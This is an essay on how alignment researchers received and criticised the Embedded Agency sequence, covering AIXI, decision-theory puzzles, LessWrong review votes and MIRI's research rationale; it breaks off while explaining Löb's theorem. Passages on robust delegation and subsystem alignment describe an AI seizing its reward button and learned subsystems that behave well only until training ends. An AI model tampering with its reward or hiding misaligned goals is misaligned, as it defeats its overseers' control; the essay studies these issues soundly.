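# How alignment researchers received and criticised the Embedded Agency sequence

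## What the Embedded Agency sequence said

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is an illustrated series of posts about agents that are physically part of the world they act on. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to reach a goal, whether a person or an AI system that runs a warehouse. Demski and Garrabrant argue that standard theories of rational choice describe an agent outside its world and fail in specific ways when applied to an agent inside it. The series became a reference point in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Many readers in the field valued it as a clear account of what nobody yet understands about agents, while others doubted that people building safe machine-learning systems needed any of it.

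Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In January 2021, MIRI's home page described its work as "foundational mathematical research" to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. In November 2018, MIRI had written that it aimed to clear up enough basic confusion about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about the technical risks before the technology could cause a catastrophe (MIRI 2018).

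The series comes from *agent foundations*, the branch of this work that seeks a basic theory of reasoning, goals and choice in agents. MIRI had set out a programme in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), and the series largely regroups that older set of problems around one question. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (March 2018) already contained the four problem areas that the series would explain, though one was then called "naturalized world-models". MIRI switched to "embedded" because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the answer was always "embedded".

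The first post, "Embedded Agents", appeared on 29 October 2018, the day the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site built by the team behind the web forum LessWrong, came out of beta. MIRI (2018) announced the series as an introduction to its research and ran a longer text version beside the hand-drawn one. *Decision Theory* (2018) followed on 31 October, then *Embedded World-Models* (2018), *Robust Delegation* (2018) on 4 November and *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) on 6 November. The series closed on 8 November with *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), an afterword on the authors' motives. In its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI called the finished series its "new core introductory resource" to agent foundations. A single-page text version went up on the forum on 15 November, and a lightly rewritten paper followed on the preprint server arXiv in February 2019.

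In August 2020 the two authors substantially expanded every version. Demski explained in the announcement, *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020), that the old text had often pointed towards ideas without explaining them adequately. Topics once covered in a few sentences got their own sections, and the last part gained a discussion of learned systems that behave well only until training ends. Critics who wrote in 2018 and 2019 were therefore reading a less detailed text than the one online now.

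### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

The series opens with two cartoon robots. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his mind. If he is unsure which game he is playing, he holds every possible game in his mind, and for each one he knows exactly what each button press would do. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain and he isn't trying to improve it.

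"Embedded Agency" uses the example of Emmy, an agent who is part of her environment. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller, and there is no function that takes her choices as input. Which action she takes is itself a fact about the environment. Since she will take only one action, it is not obvious what it means to say that she chose a better one over a worse one.

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. In each of a fixed number of rounds, AIXI sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts by considering every computer program that could be the environment. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program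 with about a millionth. After each round, AIXI discards the programs whose output does not match what it has seen. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward it can expect from each option through the final round, averaging over the remaining programs by weight and assuming that it will also choose as well as possible later. It then takes the option with the highest average. AIXI can therefore choose an action that earns little now if the information it yields leads to enough reward later, which is how it comes to explore.

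No computer could run AIXI, but every environment it considers is computable, so the agent has to be more powerful than anything in its world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents *dualistic*, and other writers call them *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

Their complaint is not that AIXI is impractical. They side with the theorist in an imagined quarrel with a programmer, who objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is there to explain something which also matters for programs that people can run. AIXI does this well for Alexei, and Garrabrant wants an equally good understanding of Emmy. What bothers the authors is that AIXI defines rational behaviour by making the agent far larger than the world it has to learn about. They grant that it captures one part of real agency, the part that resembles weighing up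 a good enough set of hypotheses. Emmy, they argue, also faces problems of a different kind, because she differs from AIXI in four ways:

1. She has no clean inputs and outputs. The world may contain copies of her, or people who can predict her, so there is no single channel through which her choices reach it.
2. She is smaller than her world. She cannot store even one complete description of it, since the description would have to include everything in her own head.
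3. She can reason about herself and change herself. If she improves the way she thinks, she needs some assurance that the improved Emmy will still pursue her goals.
4. She consists of ordinary parts, the same stuff as everything around her, and some of those parts may end up working against the rest.

### The four problem areas

Each of the four differences leads to an area of open problems. The first area is *decision theory*, the theory of how to choose. The simplest form of optimisation takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function, so to compare her options she needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if she took an action that she will not in fact take.

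Suppose Emmy and a second robot with the same source code and past experiences must separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does slightly better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, Emmy should defect, because her choice does not cause the other robot's. Under evidential decision theory, which counts what an action is evidence of, she should cooperate, because if she does, her twin almost certainly does too. Hutter himself had worked on this difficulty. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) observed that calculating expected utility is no longer straightforward when agent and environment are not separate, and that the literature had split between these two theories. For Demski and Garrabrant,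 the puzzle is where Emmy should draw the boundary around herself, and so whether she controls one robot or both. They also describe a simpler case, the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove facts about its own behaviour takes $5 when it could have had $10.

Experiment does not always settle such questions. An agent could occasionally act at random and record what follows, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. But if a candidate for a job as a security guard has an interviewer who can read her source code, a single random theft might do her no harm, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. A settled disposition to steal would lose her the job, but her random trials would not reveal this, because they only show what happens when she steals unpredictably.

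The second area, *embedded world-models*, covers problems that arise because Emmy is smaller than the world. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. Most of the guarantees that make this attractive assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set. Without it, the reasoner may never settle on an answer. For example, if someone considers only the hypotheses "40% heads" and "60% heads" and tosses a fair coin forever, their confidence will keep swinging between the two. Emmy's hypotheses never include the true one for the world as a whole, because Emmy is too small to hold an exact model of it.

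Even with a correct theory of physics, Emmy, the sequence's embedded agent, could work out only a few of its consequences, whereas standard Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Problems also arise when a model is part of what it models. Embedded Agency gives the example of a map showing the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map of the route can be accurate.

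*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that is not capable enough to achieve its own goals. It can build a tool, create a successor or learn, and in each case something weaker has to set up something stronger and make sure that it stays faithful to the original goals. For an embedded agent these are versions of one problem, because its future self is part of the world, just as a tool or a successor is.

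If a programmer rewards AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something she likes, AIXI would do better by seizing the button than by working out what she wants. Researchers call this *wireheading*. Sealing the button in a box inside the machine does not help, because a system that seeks high output from the box still has a reason to tamper with it. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a change that does help. The system scores the predicted results of its plans by its current standard, so a plan to rewrite that standard scores badly. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this makes the original problem vanish after so many other patches fail. But somebody still has to supply the right standard. If the system learns it from what humans want, it could succeed too easily, for example by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

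The fourth area, *subsystem alignment*, is about conflict inside the agent. A system that builds houses may hand the staircase to a subsystem, which should care about stairs only as parts of houses. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the difficulty may be manageable when designers create the subsystem on purpose, and it treats subsystems that nobody designed as the greater concern. To get a translation program, for example, machine-learning researchers search a vast space of programs for one that scores well, rather than writing it by hand. In a rich enough space, the winning program may itself search for ways to reach some goal. Such a program is a *mesa-optimiser*, and to be selected it only needs a goal that serves the intended one during training. *Embedded Agency* gives evolution as a precedent, since evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things.

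The 2020 version includes a short argument that testing often could not catch a bad program before anyone relies on it. Suppose the aim is a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster with L than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible test is long enough. Averaging over all programs of that length still leaves an unmanageable delay, because the number of programs grows only exponentially. The argument applies to arbitrary programs that the tester cannot read, and it leaves open how far a tester could get by inspecting the program.

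Demski and Garrabrant warn twice that the four areas are not separate problems. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she consists of parts. If her world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, and then her inputs and outputs are no longer well defined. In one of their examples, a card game, a solution in one area fails because of another. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is.

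If she draws a low card, showing it brings p down to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's best estimate is one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. So she does best to follow the rule she would have committed to before the draw, even when her card makes her want to break it. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* always chooses this way. This works as long as the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Emmy's earlier self could not, because Emmy is smaller than her world and has to think of new possibilities as she goes along.

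## Why readers praised it

Readers praised the sequence in comments under the posts, starting in the week it appeared, and again in a forum-wide vote a year later. They praised it for different reasons. A reader can find the explanation clear without valuing the research, or use its terms while rejecting its argument, but a reader who says it addresses the right questions about agents is endorsing the research itself.

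### A way into MIRI's research

Several readers said MIRI's work finally made sense to them. One commented on the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, that they now had some understanding of what agent foundations was about. Another wrote that, after reading the sequence, they felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time.

LessWrong users had argued for years over puzzles in decision theory, such as how Emmy should act towards a copy of herself, and over several rival theories meant to solve them. One commenter had not seen clearly how these were related until "Embedded Agency" presented them all as consequences of agents being inside their environments. The commenter also came away with a better idea of where AIXI falls short.

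Readers also liked the presentation. One who nominated the opening post for the later vote said they did not know the formal work well enough to draw intuitions from it, so they valued having the intuitions spelled out. Others liked the drawings, or that the four topics now had names and were presented together. A reader with no technical background, who was doing research for a novel, found the sequence easy to follow.

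LessWrong's moderators promoted both the opening post and the full text to "curated", their selection of recommended posts. The moderator who promoted the opening post thought the sequence might be their favourite writing of the past year, and liked how it connected theoretical results to lessons for everyday reasoning. In the note on the full text, a moderator called the content important and praised the piece as an example of writing that explains instead of trying to persuade. They also recommended the last part, on looking for fundamental confusions, as a model for psychology and economics. Readers already curious about agents will welcome this approach, but it gives sceptics little argument that the questions matter for AI, and later critics complained about that.

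Readers also upvoted the full text more than they argued with it. In LessWrong's listing for 15 November 2018, it has 209 karma points (the forum's score from readers' votes) and 17 comments. Paul Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", posted the same day, has 67 points and 84 comments. The comparison is a little unfair, since readers had already had two weeks to discuss the sequence in the comments on its separate parts.

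### The claim that it asked the right questions

One reader called Embedded Agency the first thing they had read about AI alignment that was "actually asking the right questions". They liked that it aimed for a "gears-level" understanding of agents, forum jargon for knowing how the parts of a thing produce its behaviour, and did not confine itself to a sub-problem or a marginal improvement. They saw the sequence as a list of everything researchers would have to work out before they understood agents as well as people understand refrigerators.

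How useful the list is depends largely on that comparison. Engineers understand a refrigerator well enough to say what each part does, predict what will happen when one fails and design a better model. If researchers must understand agents that well before anyone can build safe ones, a list of what they don't yet know is extremely useful. But a developer might need only a narrower assurance, such as that one particular trained model will not deceive its users, and could conceivably get it without a general theory of agents. The comment gives no argument on this point. It also claims more for the list than Garrabrant did, who declined to give a figure when another reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represented.

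One commenter under the full text, who had complained about MIRI in the past, gave more guarded praise. They were impressed, especially by the material on embedded agents, and concluded that MIRI's researchers were less confused about some questions of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, than the commenter had thought. They would still have framed some issues differently, but could now "complain far less". This counts for more than a supporter's enthusiasm because the content changed a sceptic's mind. But the praise was for how well MIRI's researchers understood certain philosophical questions, and a reader could agree with it while doubting that the answers would help anyone align an AI system. Some early commenters also disputed the technical claims, including the claim that an agent smaller than its world cannot reason in the standard Bayesian way.

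### A vocabulary that lasted

Another reader said the sequence had significantly changed how they understood the main challenges in AI safety. They said it had also given them language for explaining why complex game-theoretic problems are so poorly specified, and that its terms had become basic to their thinking.

One commenter wondered whether embedded agency was much the same as *embodied cognition*, an idea from the philosophy of mind. Someone replied that an embedded agent need not have a body, despite the cartoon robots. An AI system that can't directly sense or move anything still runs on physical hardware, and that alone can raise all the same problems. Another commenter said that embodied cognition is about how an agent is embodied, while embedded agency is about the fact that it is embodied at all.

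Forum writers soon applied the term to new subjects. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019) applies the sequence's problem classes to people. To build an AI system that respects what humans want, researchers must first define what humans want, and humans are also smaller than their world and unaware of much that follows from their own beliefs. The post therefore argues that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties in defining human values are those of embedded agents in general. When nominations for the 2018 vote began, one user's list, *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review*, recommended a post because it could help many people do "embedded agency research", treating the phrase as the name of an existing field.

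The sequence also shaped LessWrong's wiki. The wiki's *agent foundations* page lists the field's fundamental confusions, most of them taken from the sequence. The embedded agency page credits Demski and Garrabrant with the canonical account, and adds that the subject is not a fully formalised research agenda.

Links to the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, give a rough idea of how long interest lasted. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists about 80 later posts and comments that link to it, dating from the day after publication to March 2026. The number of links peaked at 21 in 2020, and there were 10 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. Links can also come from critics or events notices, so these counts show only that people kept finding the post worth linking to. Users also still file new work under "embedded agency", the heading that Demski and Garrabrant made familiar, including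 a February 2026 post on whether the market's invisible hand is an agent.

### Use in teaching

Within three months, the sequence by Demski and Garrabrant was the entire reading list for a university seminar. Adrià Garriga Alonso of the University of Cambridge led the two-hour session on embedded agency at the engineering department on 30 January 2019, in a series called Engineering Safe AI. According to the announcement, some people considered the theory of embedded agency key to important safety problems, such as wireheading and proving that a system will stay aligned when it modifies itself, while others thought it was "not so important". The group planned to discuss how much continuing the work mattered, so the organisers could use the sequence as an introduction without first agreeing that the research was needed.

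A translator also began a Russian version and asked which Russian word to use for "embedded". Russian has one word for how the integers are embedded in the real numbers, as one mathematical structure inside another, and a different word for how a graphics processor is embedded in a laptop. The translator leaned towards the second word, which fits the sequence's picture of Emmy.

### The LessWrong 2018 Review

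The Review was LessWrong's first attempt to judge a whole year's posts in hindsight. Users nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from 2018, and the organisers published the results on 24 January 2020. "Embedded Agents" came first of 75 posts, with 209 points. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a defence of MIRI's style of research by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, came second with 183, and the third post had 133. The organisers also counted Alignment Forum users' votes separately, and the same three posts led in the same order, with 101, 81 and 61 points.

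The high placing of "Embedded Agents" is fairly secure. Most posts drew between 10 and 20 voters, and the organisers warned that a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places. But they thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top could have placed much differently. One voter gave "Embedded Agents" an unusually strong vote of 17, but without that vote it would have led with 192 points.

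Single votes mattered more further down the ranking. Commenters in *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a discussion under the results, noted that one person spent 465 of their 500 points on a vote of −30 against "Realism about rationality". In that post, Richard Ngo questions whether rationality has the kind of precise theory that agent foundations seeks. The post tied for 55th with 25 points, despite another voter's +18. Without the −30, it would have had 55 points and placed about 31st. Its low rank is therefore poor evidence that voters rejected Ngo's doubts.

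The Review's results differed from the upvotes of 2018. A commenter found a correlation of only 0.355 between a post's karma and its total in the vote, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation. In LessWrong's listing of posts from 2018, "Embedded Agents" has 222 points of karma and an essay on insight meditation has 223, but the essay received 60 points in the Review. Voters still rated "Embedded Agents" highly a year later.

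But only 59 of 430 eligible users voted, and they were hardly neutral. Yudkowsky had founded the forum and co-founded MIRI, and the voters' two top-ranked posts both set out the thinking behind MIRI's research. One commenter on the results worried that people had ranked posts partly by prestige, though the commenter thought the outcome had mostly tracked truth and usefulness. Their main evidence was an unpopular author's post that ended on −142, a score they did not believe the text alone could explain. A respected institute's reputation could presumably raise a post's score in the same way.

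The vote also covered only the opening post, which leaves most of the technical detail to later parts. One reader would have preferred to nominate the full text. A LessWrong reviewer of a different series regretted that the Review had judged single posts rather than whole sequences.

The winning post, "Embedded Agents", drew little comment from reviewers. LessWrong lists two reviews of it, and the one that the Alignment Forum displays among its reviews of 2018 posts is two sentences long. That reviewer argued that the post deserved a place, insofar as alignment posts belonged in the Review at all, because it was the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda then available. Ngo's post, by contrast, drew a review that rebuilt the case against it from scratch. Whether alignment posts belonged in the Review was unsettled, and the user who had listed candidates for nomination later decided that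 those without lessons for human rationality did not need to go through it.

The organisers had wanted to learn which posts seemed useful in hindsight and which seemed sound, but each voter gave a post a single number, so the total of 209 points doesn't show why people voted as they did. Some voters may have thought that safe AI depends on solving Emmy's problems, and others may simply have been glad that someone had explained them.

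## Why the authors studied confusions instead of specific AI failures

In their afterword for MIRI, the authors write that in most cases they are not trying to connect a research problem like Emmy's with a specific way for an AI system to fail. They don't imagine that a real system will cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", and they certainly don't expect anyone to write future AI systems in second-order logic, a formal language for stating facts about numbers and sets.

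The authors take the failure of dualistic theories such as AIXI as a sign that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency. They worry that developers will be in a bad position if they still rely on those concepts when they build powerful optimisers (systems that search effectively for ways to reach a goal). They also doubt that developers will correct the concepts simply by making systems more capable. Evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of agency, and developers could likewise produce capable machines that they do not understand.

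The authors want developers to understand what goes on inside their systems and have good reason to be confident in how they will behave. They add that the separation of agent and world is an approximation that becomes less reliable as systems get smarter. The reward button from the sequence fits this claim. A programmer loses little by treating the button as a fixed input while the system is too weak to reach it, but needs to think of it as an object in the world once the system could seize it.

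The authors say that the arguments for needing any particular insight are long, and that they have not gone into them. They present the problems as intellectual puzzles instead, partly because they think curiosity is good for research. Someone who judges every question by its practical use may rely on doubtful premises to reach a firm answer early, whereas a curious person is more likely to go back and check them. In the abstract of the later paper, Demski and Garrabrant promise only an informal survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning. Readers who want the argument that AI safety needs this work therefore have to assemble it from what the authors and their colleagues wrote elsewhere.

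### Science and engineering

Garrabrant gave part of that argument under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, in a reply to the reader who had asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represented. He led MIRI's agent foundations team and did not want to sound as if he was officially defending his own research, so he described the work without saying how much of it the field needed.

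He wrote that the problems the sequence regrouped had started as a list of things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI. He didn't think it was a coincidence that they also made up one central mystery, because the people who drew up the list had been looking for unsolved mysteries relevant to AI.

Garrabrant then compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Most alignment researchers start with a plan for safe AI, look for flaws in it and try to fix them. He called this backward chaining, because the reasoning starts from the goal. In agent foundations, he and his colleagues chain forward, starting with what they can already establish and adding to it until the original problem seems easier. He admitted that these labels might sound the wrong way round, since agent foundations has a reputation for being about superintelligent machines, while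 other researchers study today's systems.

The comparison also explains why Garrabrant gave no percentage. A person who chains forward has no plan of the whole problem, so they can't divide it into shares. When asked about the other major parts, Garrabrant answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

### The robots in the maze

Garrabrant illustrated the contrast with a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had asked Hubinger to work out how a fixed number of simple robots could get through any maze if they could communicate locally. Each robot is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Like Emmy, the robots cannot rely on drawing a map, because however much memory they have, some mazes are too large to fit in it.

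Hubinger worked backward by proposing a solution, looking for a counterexample, repairing the solution and trying again. He would have finished once he could prove that no counterexample existed. Suppose the first proposal is a single robot that always keeps the wall on its right. It can fail in a maze with a free-standing block, because a robot that starts beside the block may circle it forever. A second robot could wait beside the block as a marker, so that the first can tell when it has gone all the way around. The next step is to look for a maze where the pair fails.

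Garrabrant would prove everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. He might begin with a robot that has ten internal states and is walking down a long, featureless corridor. Within ten steps, it must return to a state it has already been in. Since its surroundings look the same as before, it will then repeat a cycle of moves for as long as the corridor goes on. This rules out every plan in which one such robot has to measure a very long corridor by itself, though it doesn't provide a plan for getting through a maze.

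Hubinger pointed out that both men worked entirely in their heads, so the story does not contrast theory with experiment. But each counterexample gave one of them something to test his ideas against. Hubinger thought MIRI and Paul Christiano might differ in the same way. Both want an alignment method that works the first time anyone relies on it, and Christiano looks for one by proposing methods and searching for ways they could fail. Garrabrant doubted that the story described his approach quite correctly, but he could not think of a better story.

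Forward reasoning is easier to apply to the maze than to alignment. The puzzle has an exact statement, so Garrabrant could judge which facts were likely to be relevant and would recognise a solution once he had proved one. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI system to do what people intend. A researcher could prove many true things about agents without getting closer to such a statement, so a lot depends on the researcher's judgement about what to prove next.

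Garrabrant concluded that agent foundations is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off, for two reasons. It is meant as the start of a long research effort, and its results should still apply after large changes in how people build AI. A plan for making one kind of neural network safe may lose its value when developers switch to another design, whereas the fact about the corridor holds for any robot with ten states, whatever it is made of. Neither reason applies if advanced AI comes soon and from roughly the current methods.

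Garrabrant's later research is a good example of forward chaining. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, the host introduces it with a game of chess. Your next move affects who wins, and my guess about that move affects what I play now, which in turn affects your next move. Garrabrant was trying to find a general way to model such dependencies without starting from the notions of belief or agency. The question clearly relates to Emmy, who also has to deal with others who predict her, but it doesn't involve an AI system whose failure the mathematics would prevent.

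### Embeddedness as a clue

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI but not as a researcher, gave a similar reason for one part of the programme in *Comment on decision theory*. He wrote that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination expose gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not to make future AI systems follow a decision theory.

Bensinger compared this with probability theory. With enough trial and error, someone could build a machine that reasons well about uncertain matters without knowing any probability theory. But that person could not tell in advance which designs were promising, predict from a design how safe or capable it would be, or trace a fault to its cause. He also passed on his colleague Nate Soares's point that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering that gravity weakens with the square of distance, but is much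 easier for someone who knows the law.

A commenter on Bensinger's post, gsastry, suggested two further ideas that might lie behind MIRI's view. One is that an ideal reasoner may be like a Carnot engine, the imaginary heat engine that sets an upper limit on the efficiency of every real one. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 40% of that heat into work, however it is built. If good reasoning has similar laws, a theorist can learn something about AI systems that nobody has designed yet. When Richard Ngo questions realism about rationality, he is largely doubting that such laws exist.

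The commenter also suggested that advanced agents will come to resemble ideal ones because departures from the ideal lead to losses. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. A capable system would presumably avoid such losses. But avoiding them only requires consistent preferences, which a system can have without containing anything like the calculation that AIXI performs.

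In another discussion, a forum user who had followed this research for a decade said they had never seen a concrete account of how it would help with alignment. Bensinger replied with an example he said he had just made up. Developers find their systems with search procedures such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. The resulting systems are hard to understand and too complicated for anyone to have built by hand. A better theory of embedded agents might explain more about how optimisation works, so that developers could design more of a system themselves and leave less to the search. They could then more easily find out what the system was optimising for and limit the effort it put into particular problems.

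Tellingly, Bensinger had to invent this example on the spot, at least four years after MIRI set out its technical agenda. The weakest step is from understanding optimisation to relying less on search. Developers use search because it is easier than designing by hand, so a theory of agents would have to make hand design competitive, or at least give developers a reason to accept worse performance in return for a system they understand.

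Bensinger also read the sequence as a whole as a large collection of anomalies and contradictions in the theory of reasoning, with embeddedness as the common theme. He thought that theme might be a hint about how to make progress, since one deep insight into embedded reasoning could remove many of the obstacles at once. His main point was that a theory that breaks when an agent reflects on itself must be wrong, and that much about alignment might become clearer with a less fragile one. He was less concerned that agents would go haywire when they began to model themselves. He added that Garrabrant might disagree with him.

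Garrabrant's account of the history gives this reading some support. MIRI collected most of the problems before anyone grouped them under embeddedness, so nobody chose them to fit the theme. But the same small circle chose both the problems and the theme, and problems can share a false assumption without sharing a solution. For example, physicists who stop assuming that there is no friction still need to treat sliding blocks, falling feathers and water in pipes separately.

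### The rocket analogy

MIRI had compared alignment with space travel before. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divides a trip to the Moon into three tasks: reaching escape velocity safely, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there. The essay calls the last task "rocket alignment" and uses it to explain MIRI's focus.

Yudkowsky developed the comparison in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue set in a world where people have aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot can point a craft at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth, who works at an institute with the same initials as MIRI, replies that nobody can plot even a simplified path to the Moon. Her colleagues are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a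 spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, and tells him her mathematics relates to future rockets much less directly than he assumes.

Embedded Agency resists drawing the same straight line in its afterword, but Beth gives an extra reason to care about simple puzzles. She argues that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so since nobody can solve it, nobody is ready to plan a landing. Applied to Emmy, the argument would be that anyone who understood how to build a trustworthy agent could explain why an agent should take $10 instead of $5. The five-and-ten problem would then be a useful test of understanding, even if no real AI system ever faces it.

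The argument then depends on whether the simple problem belongs to the same subject as the hard one. The same laws of motion govern cannonballs and rockets. But the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong while searching for proofs about its own behaviour, and a developer might have good grounds to trust a trained network that doesn't search for such proofs. Readers of the dialogue can see that Beth's strange-looking problem will be useful because they already know Newton was right, but they don't know whether the same is true of problems in decision theory.

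A reviewer in the LessWrong 2018 Review, who liked the dialogue overall, thought the analogy unintentionally favoured MIRI in other ways too. Someone who understands how objects move in space and can control a rocket's engines knows most of what is needed to reach the Moon. It is less clear what a developer would adjust after learning how very intelligent agents make decisions, and the developer would still have to give the system the right goals.

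The same reviewer noticed that Yudkowsky's characters never explain why engineers cannot learn from failed launches. For AI, the usual answer is that people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. The reviewer imagined a sceptic replying that researchers could experiment, behind strong safeguards, on systems only slightly smarter than people. A defender of MIRI could answer that the results might not hold for much smarter systems. Another commenter thought it unfair to expect the dialogue to cover all this, because they saw it as only describing the kind of work MIRI thinks alignment requires.

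Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim than "Embedded Agency" does. Beth says that a plan without a rigorous account of why it should work in principle has roughly no chance of reaching the Moon, and that her institute hopes to raise the chance above zero. "Embedded Agency" says only that developers with confused concepts would be in a bad position, which could be true even if most of them succeeded.

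### When a flawed model is good enough

Newton's theory shows that people can discover a model is incomplete without learning which tasks it will fail at. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict, which physicists could not explain until Einstein did in 1915. Engineers still relied on Newton's laws to send people to the Moon. Satellite navigation, however, has to correct for relativity, which makes clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level. If engineers ignored this, the positions would drift by roughly ten kilometres a day.

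Engineers know which jobs need Einstein's physics because they can calculate how large the error would be if they used Newton's. "Embedded Agency" shows that dualistic models break down for embedded agents like Emmy, but it does not estimate how far wrong a developer would go by using one for a particular system. Its claim that the approximation gets worse as systems get smarter suggests where to look for the error. A developer would still need to know how smart a system must be before the error matters, and for which decisions.

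Practical success can also come long before the theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, and he had working engines to think about. The authors could fairly reply that early engineers learned from boiler explosions, and that AI developers may not get as many chances. But this reply depends on a claim about how AI failures will unfold, which puzzles about Emmy can't establish.

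Their example of evolution has a similar limit. It supports the claim that developers could build capable agents without understanding them, but it does not show that developers would need a theory of embedded agency to stay in control. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect what they build, run tests and stop a project, however imperfectly.

*embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* applies the authors' case to large language models. The post raises the concern that experimental safety research mostly reduces failures people have already observed and does not supply a principled way to reason about alignment. It connects this with the difficulty of proving mathematically that language models will behave as they should. But most large programs also lack such proofs, including many that have nothing to do with agents, so the difficulty is poor evidence that embeddedness is to blame.

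### What would count against the programme

The authors predict no specific failures, so good behaviour by one or many AI systems would not refute them. Rapid progress by developers who ignore agent foundations would not refute them either, because the authors' example of evolution would lead us to expect it.

The authors imply that developers with today's concepts will struggle to understand powerful systems and predict their behaviour. It would count against this view if developers who used only ordinary machine-learning ideas kept making accurate predictions in the situations where a dualistic model should be least reliable. Such situations include those where a system could tamper with its reward, change its own code or deal with copies of itself. The developers would have to make the predictions in advance. If they could only repair each failure after seeing it, they would be relying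 on trial and error, as the authors fear.

Bensinger's reading is easier to test. If researchers solved the puzzles about counterfactuals with one idea and the puzzles about world-models with an unrelated one, embeddedness would have been a poor clue, even if the solutions were useful. A single theory might also solve all the puzzles and still leave developers unable to identify a trained network's goals. In that case, MIRI would have overestimated how much the theory would help, even though it was right about agents.

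Evidence against forward chaining is the hardest to specify, because Garrabrant set no date by which the alignment problem should start to look easier, so MIRI's later assessments had no such deadline to rely on. A few years without a breakthrough could mean that MIRI's approach was wrong or just that it needed much more time. Smaller signs of progress would help to distinguish these cases. For example, a theorem about how an agent can trust its own reasoning might shorten the work on how it can trust a successor, or a researcher outside the field might use one of the new concepts to predict something about a trained network.

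## The objection that separating agent from environment is not a mistake

Some readers doubted that Emmy's puzzles were real puzzles. A few thought the paradoxes came from unrealistic assumptions about what an agent knows. Others thought that any agent has to treat its actions as inputs to the world, as Alexei does. Much of the dispute concerns the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that only wants money can take either $5 or $10 and takes the $5.

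### How an agent proves itself into taking $5

Demski and Garrabrant set out the problem as two short programs. One is the universe, U, which returns whatever number the agent returns: 5 if the agent takes the $5, and 10 if it takes the $10. The other is the agent, A. Each program can refer to the other's source code, and the agent can also refer to its own. The agent works like this:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
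2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising, because it takes the $5 only if it can prove that doing so pays more than taking the larger sum, and one would expect no such proof to exist.

The explanation needs two facts about logic. One is that "if p, then q" counts as false only when p is true and q is false. "If 7 is even, then the Moon is made of cheese" is therefore a true statement. The other is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P standing for "P is provable", it reads:

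□(□P → P) → □P

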